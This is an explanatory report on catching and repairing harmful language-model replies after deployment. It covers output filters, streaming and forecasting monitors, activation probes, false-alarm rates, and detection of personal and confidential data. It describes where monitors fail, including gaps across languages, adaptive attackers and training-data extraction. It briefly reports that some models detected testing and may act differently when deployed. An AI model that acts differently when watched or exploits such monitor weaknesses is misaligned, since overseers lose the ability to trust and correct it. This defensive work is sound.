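# Detecting and correcting harmful language model outputs after deployment

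## The layers of a deployed model and the kinds of harmful output

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots, customer-service assistants and writing tools run on such models, and some of their replies do harm. A reply may belittle a group of people, favour a job applicant because of a name, or disclose a home address or a company's prices. Organisations that run these systems have to find the harmful replies and repair whatever produced them. Post-hoc correction means any repair made after the model has generated the text, from masking a phone number in one reply to retraining the model.

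Organisations also test models before release, but these tests miss some problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently once deployed. A company may therefore ask its model a question a hundred times without getting a harmful answer, and later hear from a user who got one.

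### How a service produces a reply

The model at the centre of a service consists largely of weights, numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. The training software compares each prediction with the real text, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly. According to *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, this cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training shifts the language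 model towards replies with high predicted ratings. Private passages can enter the weights during pretraining, and the later stages can add the prejudices of whoever chose the examples or gave the ratings.

The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the input changes from one reply to the next, and the user writes only part of it. Suppose a housing association runs a chat assistant, and a tenant asks why her rent has risen. Application code, the ordinary software around the model, combines her question with other text. It adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which might tell the model to discuss only housing. It may also perform retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and adding the relevant ones, such as the rent policy and her file. Conversation memory supplies her earlier messages and, in some services, facts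 saved from previous sessions.

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The service picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many services pick partly at random, which is one reason the tenant might get a different answer tomorrow.

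Before the user reads the answer, a separate program called an output filter may inspect it and let it pass, mask parts of it or block it. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, built a set of these filters at IBM because organisations often cannot constrain a deployed model directly, due to cost or limited access. Their detectors are small models with roughly 30 million weights, compared with billions in a language model, so checking a reply takes little computation compared with generating it. Finally, the application code displays the reply and often logs the exchange.

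### Who can change each layer

The developer trains the model and can change its weights. The deployer offers the model to users, often without access to the weights. A company that uses its own model in its own chatbot is both. The table shows the usual division when the deployer builds on another company's model.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge, style, learned associations | Developer |
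| System prompt | Standing instructions | Deployer |
| Retrieved documents | Facts from outside the model | Deployer, or whoever maintains the documents |
| Conversation memory | Earlier messages, saved facts about the user | User and deployer |
| Output filter | A check on the finished text | Deployer, or developer if the filter is part of the developer's service |
| Application code | Assembly of the input, display, logs | Deployer |

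How much control a deployer has depends on how it obtained the model. Barberá describes three arrangements. In the most common, the deployer sends text to the developer's computers and receives replies. The weights stay hidden, though some developers let customers fine-tune the model. A deployer can also adapt an existing model, often one with published weights, and sometimes does so on its own machines. Finally, an organisation can train a model itself, which gives it full control but takes a great deal of computing power and expertise.

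The terms in the EU's AI Act do not match these roles exactly. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore be the provider of that product without having trained or modified the model.

The deployer does not fully control even the instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's explanation of the document that sets out how its models should behave, describes a ranking that gives every instruction a level of authority. Users and the businesses that build on the models cannot override the hard rules, but they can change a much larger set of defaults. For example, the default is to avoid abuse, but a user who asks for a mocking speech about himself should generally get one. Whether an insult is a fault can therefore depend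 on whether the user asked for it.

The ability to modify a model and knowledge of how it is used also tend to lie with different organisations. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a teaching text on European data protection law, observes that model providers have the expertise to modify a model but lack the context of each business that uses it. The businesses, which do have that context, usually cannot alter the model. If the housing association finds that its assistant writes more curtly to tenants with foreign names, it can change the system prompt, add a filter, switch to another model or complain to the developer. But if the behaviour comes from the model's weights, the association cannot change the weights to remove it.

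### Four kinds of harmful content

Biased output systematically describes or serves some groups differently from others, to their disadvantage or in line with a stereotype. For example, a story-writing assistant is biased if it makes the surgeon a man and the nurse a woman in nearly every story. Discriminatory output treats a person worse because of a group they belong to. An example is a recruitment assistant that receives the same CV under the names Emily and Fatima and recommends an interview only for Emily. The two overlap, since a biased picture of who makes a good engineer can lead to a discriminatory recommendation.

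Privacy-sensitive output reveals, or claims to reveal, something about an identifiable person that the reader has no legitimate reason to know. For example, a user asks for maths tutors in a town, and the reply mentions that one of them is being treated for depression. Confidential output discloses information that an organisation has a duty or reason to keep secret, such as when a supplier's chatbot tells one customer what discount another has negotiated. This information need not concern a private individual.

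These examples differ in how much text a reviewer needs. A reviewer can spot the problem in the discount and depression examples from a single reply. But one story with a male surgeon seems unobjectionable, and a polite rejection of Fatima's CV looks reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to Emily's. Finding bias and discrimination therefore often takes many replies, or a paired test, in which a tester sends two requests that differ only in a group marker such as a name and compares the results. A single reply is enough, however, if it contains a slur or what Achintalwar and colleagues label "stigma", such as a sentence that gives facial scars as the reason for not hiring a babysitter.

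A comparison also needs a standard, such as whether half of the fictional surgeons should be women or the share should match the actual profession. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its volume on generative AI, points out that calling something a harm presumes a baseline that it makes worse, and that people can disagree about the right baseline when the suspected harm is a disparity between groups. It therefore uses examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system at all. These cases are clear, but this approach would leave out the surgeons, and an organisation that monitors for bias has to decide about them too.

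### Four sources of a privacy harm

Suppose a reply states that a named teacher has diabetes. The model may have memorised this from a web forum during pretraining, taken it from a document or an earlier message in the input, inferred it from a remark about an insulin pump, or made it up.

Memorisation occurs when a model stores training text in a form that someone can later extract. NIST warns that this is a risk even for data that appear in only a few training samples. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who showed how to extract gigabytes of training data, including personal information, from deployed models.

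A leak from the current input does not involve the training data. In the simplest case, the reply repeats a line from a file that the application code should not have fetched. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for subtler leaks that uses the personal facts assistants store about their users. The experimenters place a random selection of these facts, such as a pregnancy, in the model's input, give the model tasks, and check whether the output reveals that a particular fact was present. If it does, information irrelevant to the task has affected the reply, even if the reply never mentions it.

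Readers can infer private details from such traces. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models that wrote routine messages for users whose sensitive details they held. A recipient allowed one guess per reply could guess a detail from clues more often than the replies disclosed it outright, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Instructions to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leak but did not eliminate the clues. For the two models compared in detail, GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet-5.5, six of the ten attributes leaked at least 20% of the time in at least half of the tasks in which they counted as protected. Searching the replies for the sensitive words would have missed much of this leakage.

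In those experiments, the fact was in the input and the reader inferred it, but a model can also infer personal facts itself. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony* reports a study by Staab and colleagues in which models deduced personal attributes with high precision from innocuous-looking text. Removing names from the input does not prevent this, because the rest of what a person writes can still contain clues. NIST notes that even a wrong deduction can harm the person.

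When a model invents a claim about a real person, there is no source to delete. NIST calls confidently stated false content confabulation. It happens because models produce likely continuations of text, which are not always true. An invented claim can still raise privacy issues under EU data protection law. As *Data Protection and Large Language Models* explains, a statement that someone can link to an identifiable person may be personal data whether or not it is true. If it is personal data, the law also requires it to be accurate.

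Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, use a different division, with five kinds of incident. These include breaches that expose stored chats without any action by the model, and the gathering of scattered public facts. In one of their examples, a research tool found the name of a person's cat, a detail of the kind people use to recover passwords, in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Under the fourfold division this is a leak from the current input, because the web page became part of the input when the tool fetched it. Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats, and less than 8% dealt with leaks through agents, inference and the gathering of public facts combined. Researchers have therefore studied methods for finding and repairing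 memorised text far more than methods for the other sources.

### What a correction can repair, and in what order

A correction can apply to a single reply, the service or the model. Suppose the housing association's assistant has told a tenant about her neighbour's arrears. Deleting the sentence from the saved conversation repairs only that reply, and the next tenant who asks a similar question may be told the same thing. Blocking retrieval of the neighbour's file or adding a filter rule repairs the service without changing the model's weights. Repairing the model means changing those weights through further fine-tuning, retraining, or unlearning, which is training that tries to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining from scratch. Changing the weights would achieve nothing in this case, because they never contained the information about the arrears.

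The first step is to detect harmful outputs, through a filter, a sample of the logs or a complaint. A detector's recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Where harmful outputs are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Achintalwar and colleagues report that IBM's detector for veiled hatred, used in an experimental service with more than 25,000 internal users, labelled too much innocuous text as hateful, and did so with high confidence. Letting the detector abstain from doubtful cases improved its results on the remaining texts, but someone else still has to decide the doubtful cases.

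A flag or complaint only raises a suspicion, so a person then has to confirm that the reply is harmful in its context. Escalation then passes the case to someone with the authority and technical access to act on it, possibly at another company. Containment stops the harm from recurring while its cause is still unknown. The housing association might switch off retrieval for a day or return users to an earlier version of the model or its configuration, which is called a rollback. Staff can then look for the layer at fault and repair it. They test the repair by repeating the original request many times, because replies vary, and they check that ordinary questions about rent still get useful answers. Finally, the organisation notifies those it has to tell, such as the neighbour, a regulator or business customers. Some legal deadlines run from the moment an organisation learns of an incident,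 so it may have to send the notice before it finds the cause.

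## Checking replies before and while users read them

An output filter gives an organisation its first chance to catch a harmful reply, before the user reads it or while they are reading. Most of these filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories. The application code sends the classifier the reply, often with the user's question, and the classifier scores it for each category of harm. If a score reaches the threshold for its category, the service takes the action the deployer has chosen, such as masking a phone number or blocking the whole reply.

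### From a score to an action

Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which hosts language models for other businesses, works this way. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure runs prompts and replies through classifiers that rate the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it filters out text rated medium or high in any category. Customers can set a stricter or looser threshold for each category, and different thresholds for prompts and replies. Suppose a tenant tells the housing association's assistant that a neighbour attacked her. A reply explaining how to report the assault might be rated low for violence. The default setting would then let it through, while the strictest would block it.

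The names of the settings are easy to misread. The "low" setting catches the most text because it filters everything of low severity or higher, although Microsoft, in its guide to guardrails, labels it the least restrictive.

A filter can only find what its categories cover. Azure's hate category includes discriminatory language about a group, so it might catch a slur, but a polite rejection of Fatima's CV contains no such language. None of the four categories covers a neighbour's rent arrears, though Azure has a separate classifier for personal information.

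Once a filter has flagged a reply, the simplest response is to block it and show a notice instead. Another option is masking, which hides only the flagged details and keeps the rest of the text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers either block text that contains personal details or replace the details with tags such as NAME-1. Masking sometimes hides too little. For example, "NAME-1 at number 12 owes £900" still identifies a neighbour by their house number.

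The service can also ask the model for a new reply, which may be harmless because replies vary, but this does not always work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers that can stop a reply partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, so the application should try a different Claude model. To continue the conversation, the application also has to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the refusal.

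The service can also have a language model rewrite the flagged text to remove the problem, then run the new version through the filter. If the assistant has insulted a tenant while explaining her rent, a rewrite can drop the insult and keep the explanation. But the rewriting model can also drop a condition, soften a warning or add something untrue. A filter for abusive language will not detect that "you may owe £200" has become "you owe £200". Some replies also need to include offensive text. If a tenant wants help reporting a racist note, a rewrite that paraphrases the note damages her evidence.

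Rewording a reply also does not reverse a discriminatory decision. If the recruitment assistant rejects Fatima and gives her nationality as the reason, a rewrite may delete the reason but leave the rejection. This removes the sentence that would have alerted a reviewer, so a service that rewrites replies needs to keep the originals.

The application code also has to check whether the filter ran and what it did. If Azure's filter is down or takes too long, the reply goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. Anthropic's refusals are marked as successful responses, so a dashboard that counts only errors won't include them.

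### When the check takes place

Most chat services stream their replies, which means they display the text as the model generates it. A filter can check the whole reply before the user sees any of it, check it in pieces, or let the text through immediately and check it afterwards.

Holding the whole reply gives the classifier the most context and leaves every action available, but the user has to wait. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured streaming delays on replies that averaged 160 tokens. At 40 tokens per second, a user would look at an empty screen for four seconds while the model generated a reply of that length. The check would add only 36 milliseconds.

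In the second arrangement, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it, and releases it if it passes. This is the default on both Azure and AWS. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of one check every 50 characters, or about eight English words, which is often less than a sentence. Larger chunks need fewer checks and give the classifier more context, but the user waits longer for each one.

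The delay also depends on whether the model keeps generating text during a check. Yu and colleagues divided their average reply into 16 chunks. If the model paused for each 36-millisecond check, the total delay was 576 milliseconds. They then let the model generate the next chunk while the classifier checked the last one. At speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, this cut the added delay to 36 milliseconds, because generating a chunk took longer than checking it. At 320 tokens per second, the classifier began to fall behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from replayed replies rather than a live service.

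The third arrangement adds no delay, but the user can see harmful text before the filter reacts. For Azure's version, called the asynchronous filter, Microsoft's *Content filtering* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. That is roughly 160 English words, more than the average reply in the *SentGuard* tests. The service then stops the stream, but the customer's application is responsible for removing the text already on the screen. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* states that its asynchronous mode blocks the chunks that follow a detection but cannot mask sensitive information. A deployer that relies on masking to protect names and addresses therefore has to use the buffered mode.

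| Placement | Delay from the filter | What the user may see | What the service can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply held | Full generation time plus one check | Only text that has passed | Mask, rewrite, regenerate or block |
| Buffered chunks | One chunk plus its check, then usually little | The chunks before the harmful one | Mask or block the chunk, stop the reply |
| Immediate streaming | None | Harmful text, until the delayed signal arrives | Stop the rest, remove what is on the screen |

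Developers may choose the third arrangement for speed alone. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, passes on users' suggestion to switch to the asynchronous filter if text arrives slowly and in large pieces. The switch also changes what users may be exposed to. If a reply reveals a neighbour's address or a supplier's discount, it is too late to remove it once someone has read it.

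Assistants that can take actions need checks on more than their chat replies. If the housing association's assistant sends emails, a filter on its chat replies will not inspect them. Microsoft's system can also scan what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. However, an agent's own filter settings completely replace those of the underlying model, so tightening the model's filter after an incident may not change how the agent behaves.

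### Monitors for unfinished replies

A classifier trained on complete replies often does badly on partial ones. The first chunk of a reply might be "The tenant at number 12" and the second "is three months behind with the rent". Neither chunk reveals much alone, so a streaming monitor has to consider the earlier text as well. It also has to judge sentences before they are finished.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a monitor that scores every token. To train it, they marked the harmful words in 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies by having a language model label the harmful sentences, then counting every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. During training, a second component classified each complete reply, and a penalty for disagreement between the two components helped the token scorer predict how a reply would end. In use, only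 the token scorer remains, and it stops the reply after a set number of harmful tokens, *k*. It achieved an F1 score above 0.95 after processing 18% of the tokens on average. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Here it is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes.

The number *k* matters because the monitor judges every token. If it had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm on each token, and its errors were independent, a harmless 160-token reply would have a 1.6% chance of setting it off. Waiting for several flagged tokens reduces such errors but lets more harmful text through.

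Token-level monitors may also stop replies too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tested two of them, including the one by Li and colleagues, on 300 replies in which people had marked the first harmful token. Both tended to stop before that token, which is consistent with reacting to keywords. Li and colleagues' labelling method might contribute to this, because it labels ordinary words as harmful whenever they appear in a harmful sentence.

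As a compromise, Yu and colleagues chose to check the reply after each sentence. Their monitor reads the user's question and the reply so far, and rates it as safe, uncertain or unsafe. They trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where a reply turned harmful. On one benchmark, a monitor trained only on full replies detected 61% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 89% for one trained on both full and partial replies.

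On average across five benchmarks, the monitor caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. It caught 96% of harmful replies at the first sentence on one benchmark, but only 55% on another that included the model's reasoning before its answer. The false positive rate ranged from under 5% to about 15%, depending on the benchmark.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor to forecast harm. For each partial reply in their training data, they had four language models write four continuations each. Another model scored the 16 completed replies for harm from 0 to 1, and the average became the score that the monitor learned to predict:

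estimated risk = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16

The monitor gives a high score to a partial sentence that usually leads to harmful text, even if the sentence contains nothing harmful yet. It gives a low score to an opening such as "The", because most continuations are harmless. In a test on 813 harmful replies, the largest version of the monitor intervened by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, intervened later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless replies that resembled harmful ones.

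Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average made the monitor more cautious. Timely interventions rose to 95.1%, but false positives on the harmless set rose to 6.8%. Forecasting also makes cases harder for reviewers to confirm. If the monitor stops a reply before the harmful part, the log contains no harmful text, and the reviewer can only guess what would have followed.

### Reading the model's internal activations

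The monitors above read text. An organisation that runs the model itself can also use its activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the content is harmful. The model calculates the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for the model Beam-501B at Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 weights and updates a running summary at every token, so each score reflects the earlier conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation. Because each chunk has its own label, the score can fall again when the model refuses a harmful request. A single label for the whole conversation would have treated the request and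 the refusal alike.

With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on an extra graphics processor, the service produced only 0.6% less text per second. These tests show that probes can be fast and accurate, but they covered only help with hacking, and insults or leaked diagnoses may produce different patterns in the activations.

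In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) tested a broader range of harms on a single small model. Their probe ran in less than a millisecond. On BeaverTails, a set of question-and-answer pairs whose labels include hate speech and discrimination, its F1 score was 83%, compared with 90% for the best of the much larger text classifiers. It scored 99% on a set of plainly harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that a high score depends heavily on the choice of test. Most of the tests covered prompts rather than replies.

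Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the effect of a brief harmful passage in a long document, so the team at Google DeepMind designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens or windows of text. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

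A deployer that accesses a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so it has to rely on the developer for this kind of monitoring. A probe works only with the model version it was trained on, so an organisation that rolls back a model also has to restore the matching probe.

Detecting a fault in a model's activations does not provide a way to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to flag factual errors, then tried to correct them by steering, which changes the activations during generation. Steering on the probe's signal did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The result may not carry over to abusive or private text, but it supports using a probe to stop a reply or trigger a further check rather than to repair the reply.

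### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a service sends 1,000,000 replies a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter with 90% recall flags 900 of these and misses 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless replies. Of the 10,890 flags, only 900 are correct, so precision is about 8%. In general,

precision = (recall × harmful share) / (recall × harmful share + false positive rate × harmless share)

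The effect of these flags depends on what the service does with them. If it blocks every flagged reply, 9,990 users a day lose a harmless answer. If people review the flags instead, at one minute each, the work takes about 180 hours a day. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the harmful replies. A deployer can use several thresholds, for example logging replies with middling scores and blocking only those with the highest.

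The usual remedy is a second, more careful check of the flagged replies. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true and 999 false alarms, so precision rises from 8% to about 46%. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second check wrongly dismisses 45 harmful replies and cannot recover the 100 that the first filter missed. The second check examines only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be far slower and more expensive than the first filter.

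Kramár and colleagues used a different arrangement, with two thresholds. The system passed inputs that the probe scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to a large language model. A check of this kind can also catch harmful cases that the first filter scored slightly too low to flag. When the probe referred about 8% of inputs, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. In one comparison, the combination outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The tests covered requests for help with hacking, not replies. The method did little against attackers who adapted to it.

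*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to a streaming monitor. When the monitor flags a token, a version of the same model predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply and judges whether it is safe. The reply keeps streaming during this check, and the system blocks it only if both the monitor and the second check classify it as unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the complete system wrongly blocked 7.2% on average, compared with 28.7% without the second check. Adding the second check raised the share of attacks that got through only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

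The second check therefore removed about three-quarters of the false alarms. In the example above, that would leave about 2,500 of the 9,990 false alarms. Even if the check kept all 900 true alarms, precision would be about 26%, well below the 46% in the invented case.

Reasoning before a verdict is not always worth the time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a single-step classifier with a somewhat larger model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On harmful replies, the single-step classifier had an F1 score of 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for the reasoning model, and was about 150 times as fast. When the reasoning was generated again, only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose tests were full of misleading cases and who used reasoning only on text that the first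 monitor had already flagged. Fast classifiers seem suited to most traffic, with slower models reserved for doubtful cases.

### Overblocking and differences between languages

Overblocking means stopping a reply that should have reached the user. It tends to affect people who ask about difficult subjects for good reasons. A monitor that reacts to the word "overdose" may cut off advice on preventing overdoses, and an abuse filter may stop a tenant from getting help with a racist note.

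Measured rates depend heavily on the test. The 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a publicly available monitor that checks each token, wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless replies on one benchmark and 15.3% on another in tests by Yu and colleagues. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it overblocked 22.7% of a particularly difficult set, and a smaller version overblocked 49.9%. However, the smaller version let through fewer attacks, 17% on average compared with 24%, so a low overblocking rate can simply mean that a monitor intervenes less.

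Benchmarks also contain far more sensitive material than most services handle. If the 7.41% false positive rate that Yu and colleagues measured applied to the million daily replies in the example, there would be about 74,000 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in 80 would be correct. A service that mostly discusses rent and repairs should have a much lower false positive rate. The deployer can estimate it by running the filter without blocking anything and having people check a random sample of the flags.

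Deployers that serve users in several languages need to repeat this for each one. Microsoft trained and tested its classifiers for the four main categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages but the quality might vary, and it tells customers to do their own tests. The housing association's filter might therefore be well tested for tenants who write in English but of unknown quality for those who write in Somali.

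The studies above do little to fill this gap, since Yu, Kavumba, Na and Khatri all use BeaverTails, which consists of English text. Some design choices can also cause difficulties in other languages. Yu and colleagues use punctuation to find the ends of sentences, but written Thai normally has no full stops. Fifty characters of Chinese contain far more information than fifty of English, so the same interval between checks gives the classifier a different amount of context in each language.

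A single error rate for all users can hide such differences. Suppose 95% of a service's harmful replies are in English, where the filter has 90% recall, and 5% are in a language where it has 40%. Overall recall is 87.5%, which looks acceptable, but the filter misses 60% of the harmful replies in the second language. Measuring recall separately for each language would reveal the problem. The deployer could then lower the filter's threshold for that language, translate the replies before checking them, or hold them for a slower check.

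## Detecting personal and confidential information

Filters for abusive language do not catch private information, because a polite reply can disclose it. Detectors for personal and confidential information differ mainly in the input they need. Some need only the reply, some also need a list of the organisation's secrets, and some also need information about who is reading the reply.

Suppose a tenant asks a housing association's assistant why officials keep visiting the flat next door. It replies: "Amina Warsame at number 12 owes £900. She pays with card 4111 1111 1111 1111, and her tenancy number is 40718. The arrears panel will offer her a repayment plan before it considers eviction." No single detector is likely to catch all the personal and confidential information in this reply.

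### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the form of a piece of text, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. Here it would find the card number. Other numbers have the same form, so the filter can also test the checksum, a built-in safeguard against typing errors. For card numbers, the filter starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number gives a total divisible by 10. The number in the reply gives 30, so it passes. A random number passes one time in ten, so the test removes about 90% of accidental matches.

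A number that passes a checksum may still not be a card number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of an order number with the same sixteen digits as a card number. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) Their detector, built at Cisco, flags such a number only if the text identifies it as a card number. They leave checksums to a later step because the rules vary by country and a partly masked number may still deserve review.

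Patterns miss anything without a fixed form. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio, a widely used tool that combines patterns with a small language-processing model, found 23% of the personal details that appeared in full, but only 2% of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. It found 7% of the most sensitive details, which included health, religion and criminal offences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model instructed to list personal details, found 77% of the most sensitive ones.

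Patterns can also flag too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found 75% of the personal details in transcripts of maths lessons, but only 25% of its flags were correct because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that Presidio's precision on birth dates was 51%, because its pattern matched dates of every kind.

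### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition uses the surrounding words to find names, addresses and similar details. A model labels each token as part of one of these details or as ordinary text. In the example, it would probably flag "Amina Warsame" and might flag "number 12".

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a recent detector of this type that can run on a laptop. It covers eight categories, including names, account numbers and passwords. It picks the most plausible sequence of labels rather than labelling each token separately, so it is less likely to mask only half of a name. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% recall and 94% precision on a synthetic benchmark of personal data. For passwords and access keys in program code, recall was 96.5% but precision was 75%, so a quarter of the tokens it flagged were false alarms.

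The filter depends heavily on context. In simple test sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that appeared alone. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that the filter may miss names that were rare in its training data. Such a filter might therefore protect a tenant called Emily better than one called Amina.

To compare detectors under conditions closer to those of a live service, Hsu and Berlin set each detector's thresholds so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations in any category. Their own detector then found 97.6% of the card numbers in a benchmark, compared with 68.5% and 56.8% for two larger models. It found 100% of card, social security and tax numbers in English but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. With a million replies a day, a 0.1% false positive rate would still produce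 about 1,000 false alarms a day in each of the detector's 12 categories.

Scores also depend on what the benchmark counts as personal data. One benchmark labelled "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that never mentioned passports. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same detector output against such labels instead of their own, recall fell from 97% to 74% on passport numbers and from 92% to 24% on social security numbers. A deployer therefore learns more from testing on its own labelled examples than from a published score, and it can also use those examples for training. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that an older language model overtook OpenAI's filter after fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 examples, depending on the subject and language.

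### Protected lists, fingerprints and planted markers

Neither method is likely to recognise the tenancy number 40718 as sensitive if it appears without a label. The association can, however, check replies against a protected list of its tenancy numbers. The program removes spaces and punctuation from each possible tenancy number in a reply, then looks it up in the list.

The association can store hashes of the list's entries instead of readable text. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly reverse, and the same text always gives the same code. Hashing alone does little to protect short numbers, because a thief could, for example, hash all 100,000 five-digit numbers and see which codes match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key remains secret.

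Matching against a list is reliable when the reply repeats a value in an expected form. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) used such a check to test whether models had disclosed details from synthetic records, allowing for different date formats and for diagnosis names in several languages. Two language model judges agreed with the check on about 95% of the answers they reviewed. Matching will still miss a number written out in words unless the program converts it first, and it may flag 40718 when the number is a price rather than the listed value.

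Document fingerprints detect copied passages. The program divides each confidential document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and stores a hash of each. The last sentence of the example has 13 words, so it contains nine such sequences. If the model copied it from the panel's minutes, all nine match stored hashes. Changing "repayment" to "payment" breaks five of these matches and leaves four, and a full paraphrase may leave none.

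A check that compares facts instead of words is less sensitive to rewording. In a separate copyright test, Otroshi Shahreza counted a document as reproduced without credit if the reply kept at least 60% of its key facts and 40% of its length but omitted the author and licence. The judges agreed with this check on 94% to 95% of replies. But someone must first list the key facts of every protected document.

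An organisation can also plant a unique random string, called a marker, in each confidential document. A string of 16 random letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values, so an accidental match is practically impossible. A match also shows which document leaked. But the model can use a document without copying its marker, as it did in the example, so a reply without a marker can still reveal confidential information. Recall depends on how much of each document the model copies, so recall measured on one service is a poor guide to recall on another.

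### Why the detector needs to know the reader

Even if the service masks the name, card number and tenancy number and removes the copied sentence, the reply still reveals that someone at number 12 owes £900. This is a leak if the reader is a neighbour, but not if the reader is Amina, who is entitled to know her own balance, or the rent officer, who needs it for work.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) lists the five features that matter: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and under what conditions it is shared. In the example, only the recipient changes, so a detector that receives only the text cannot tell the cases apart.

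The application code therefore has to give the detector the user's identity and access rights. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supplies the user's role and fixes it before the model starts to write. An analyst who asks about quarterly performance might learn about revenue trends, while an executive who asks the same question also learns about planned acquisitions.

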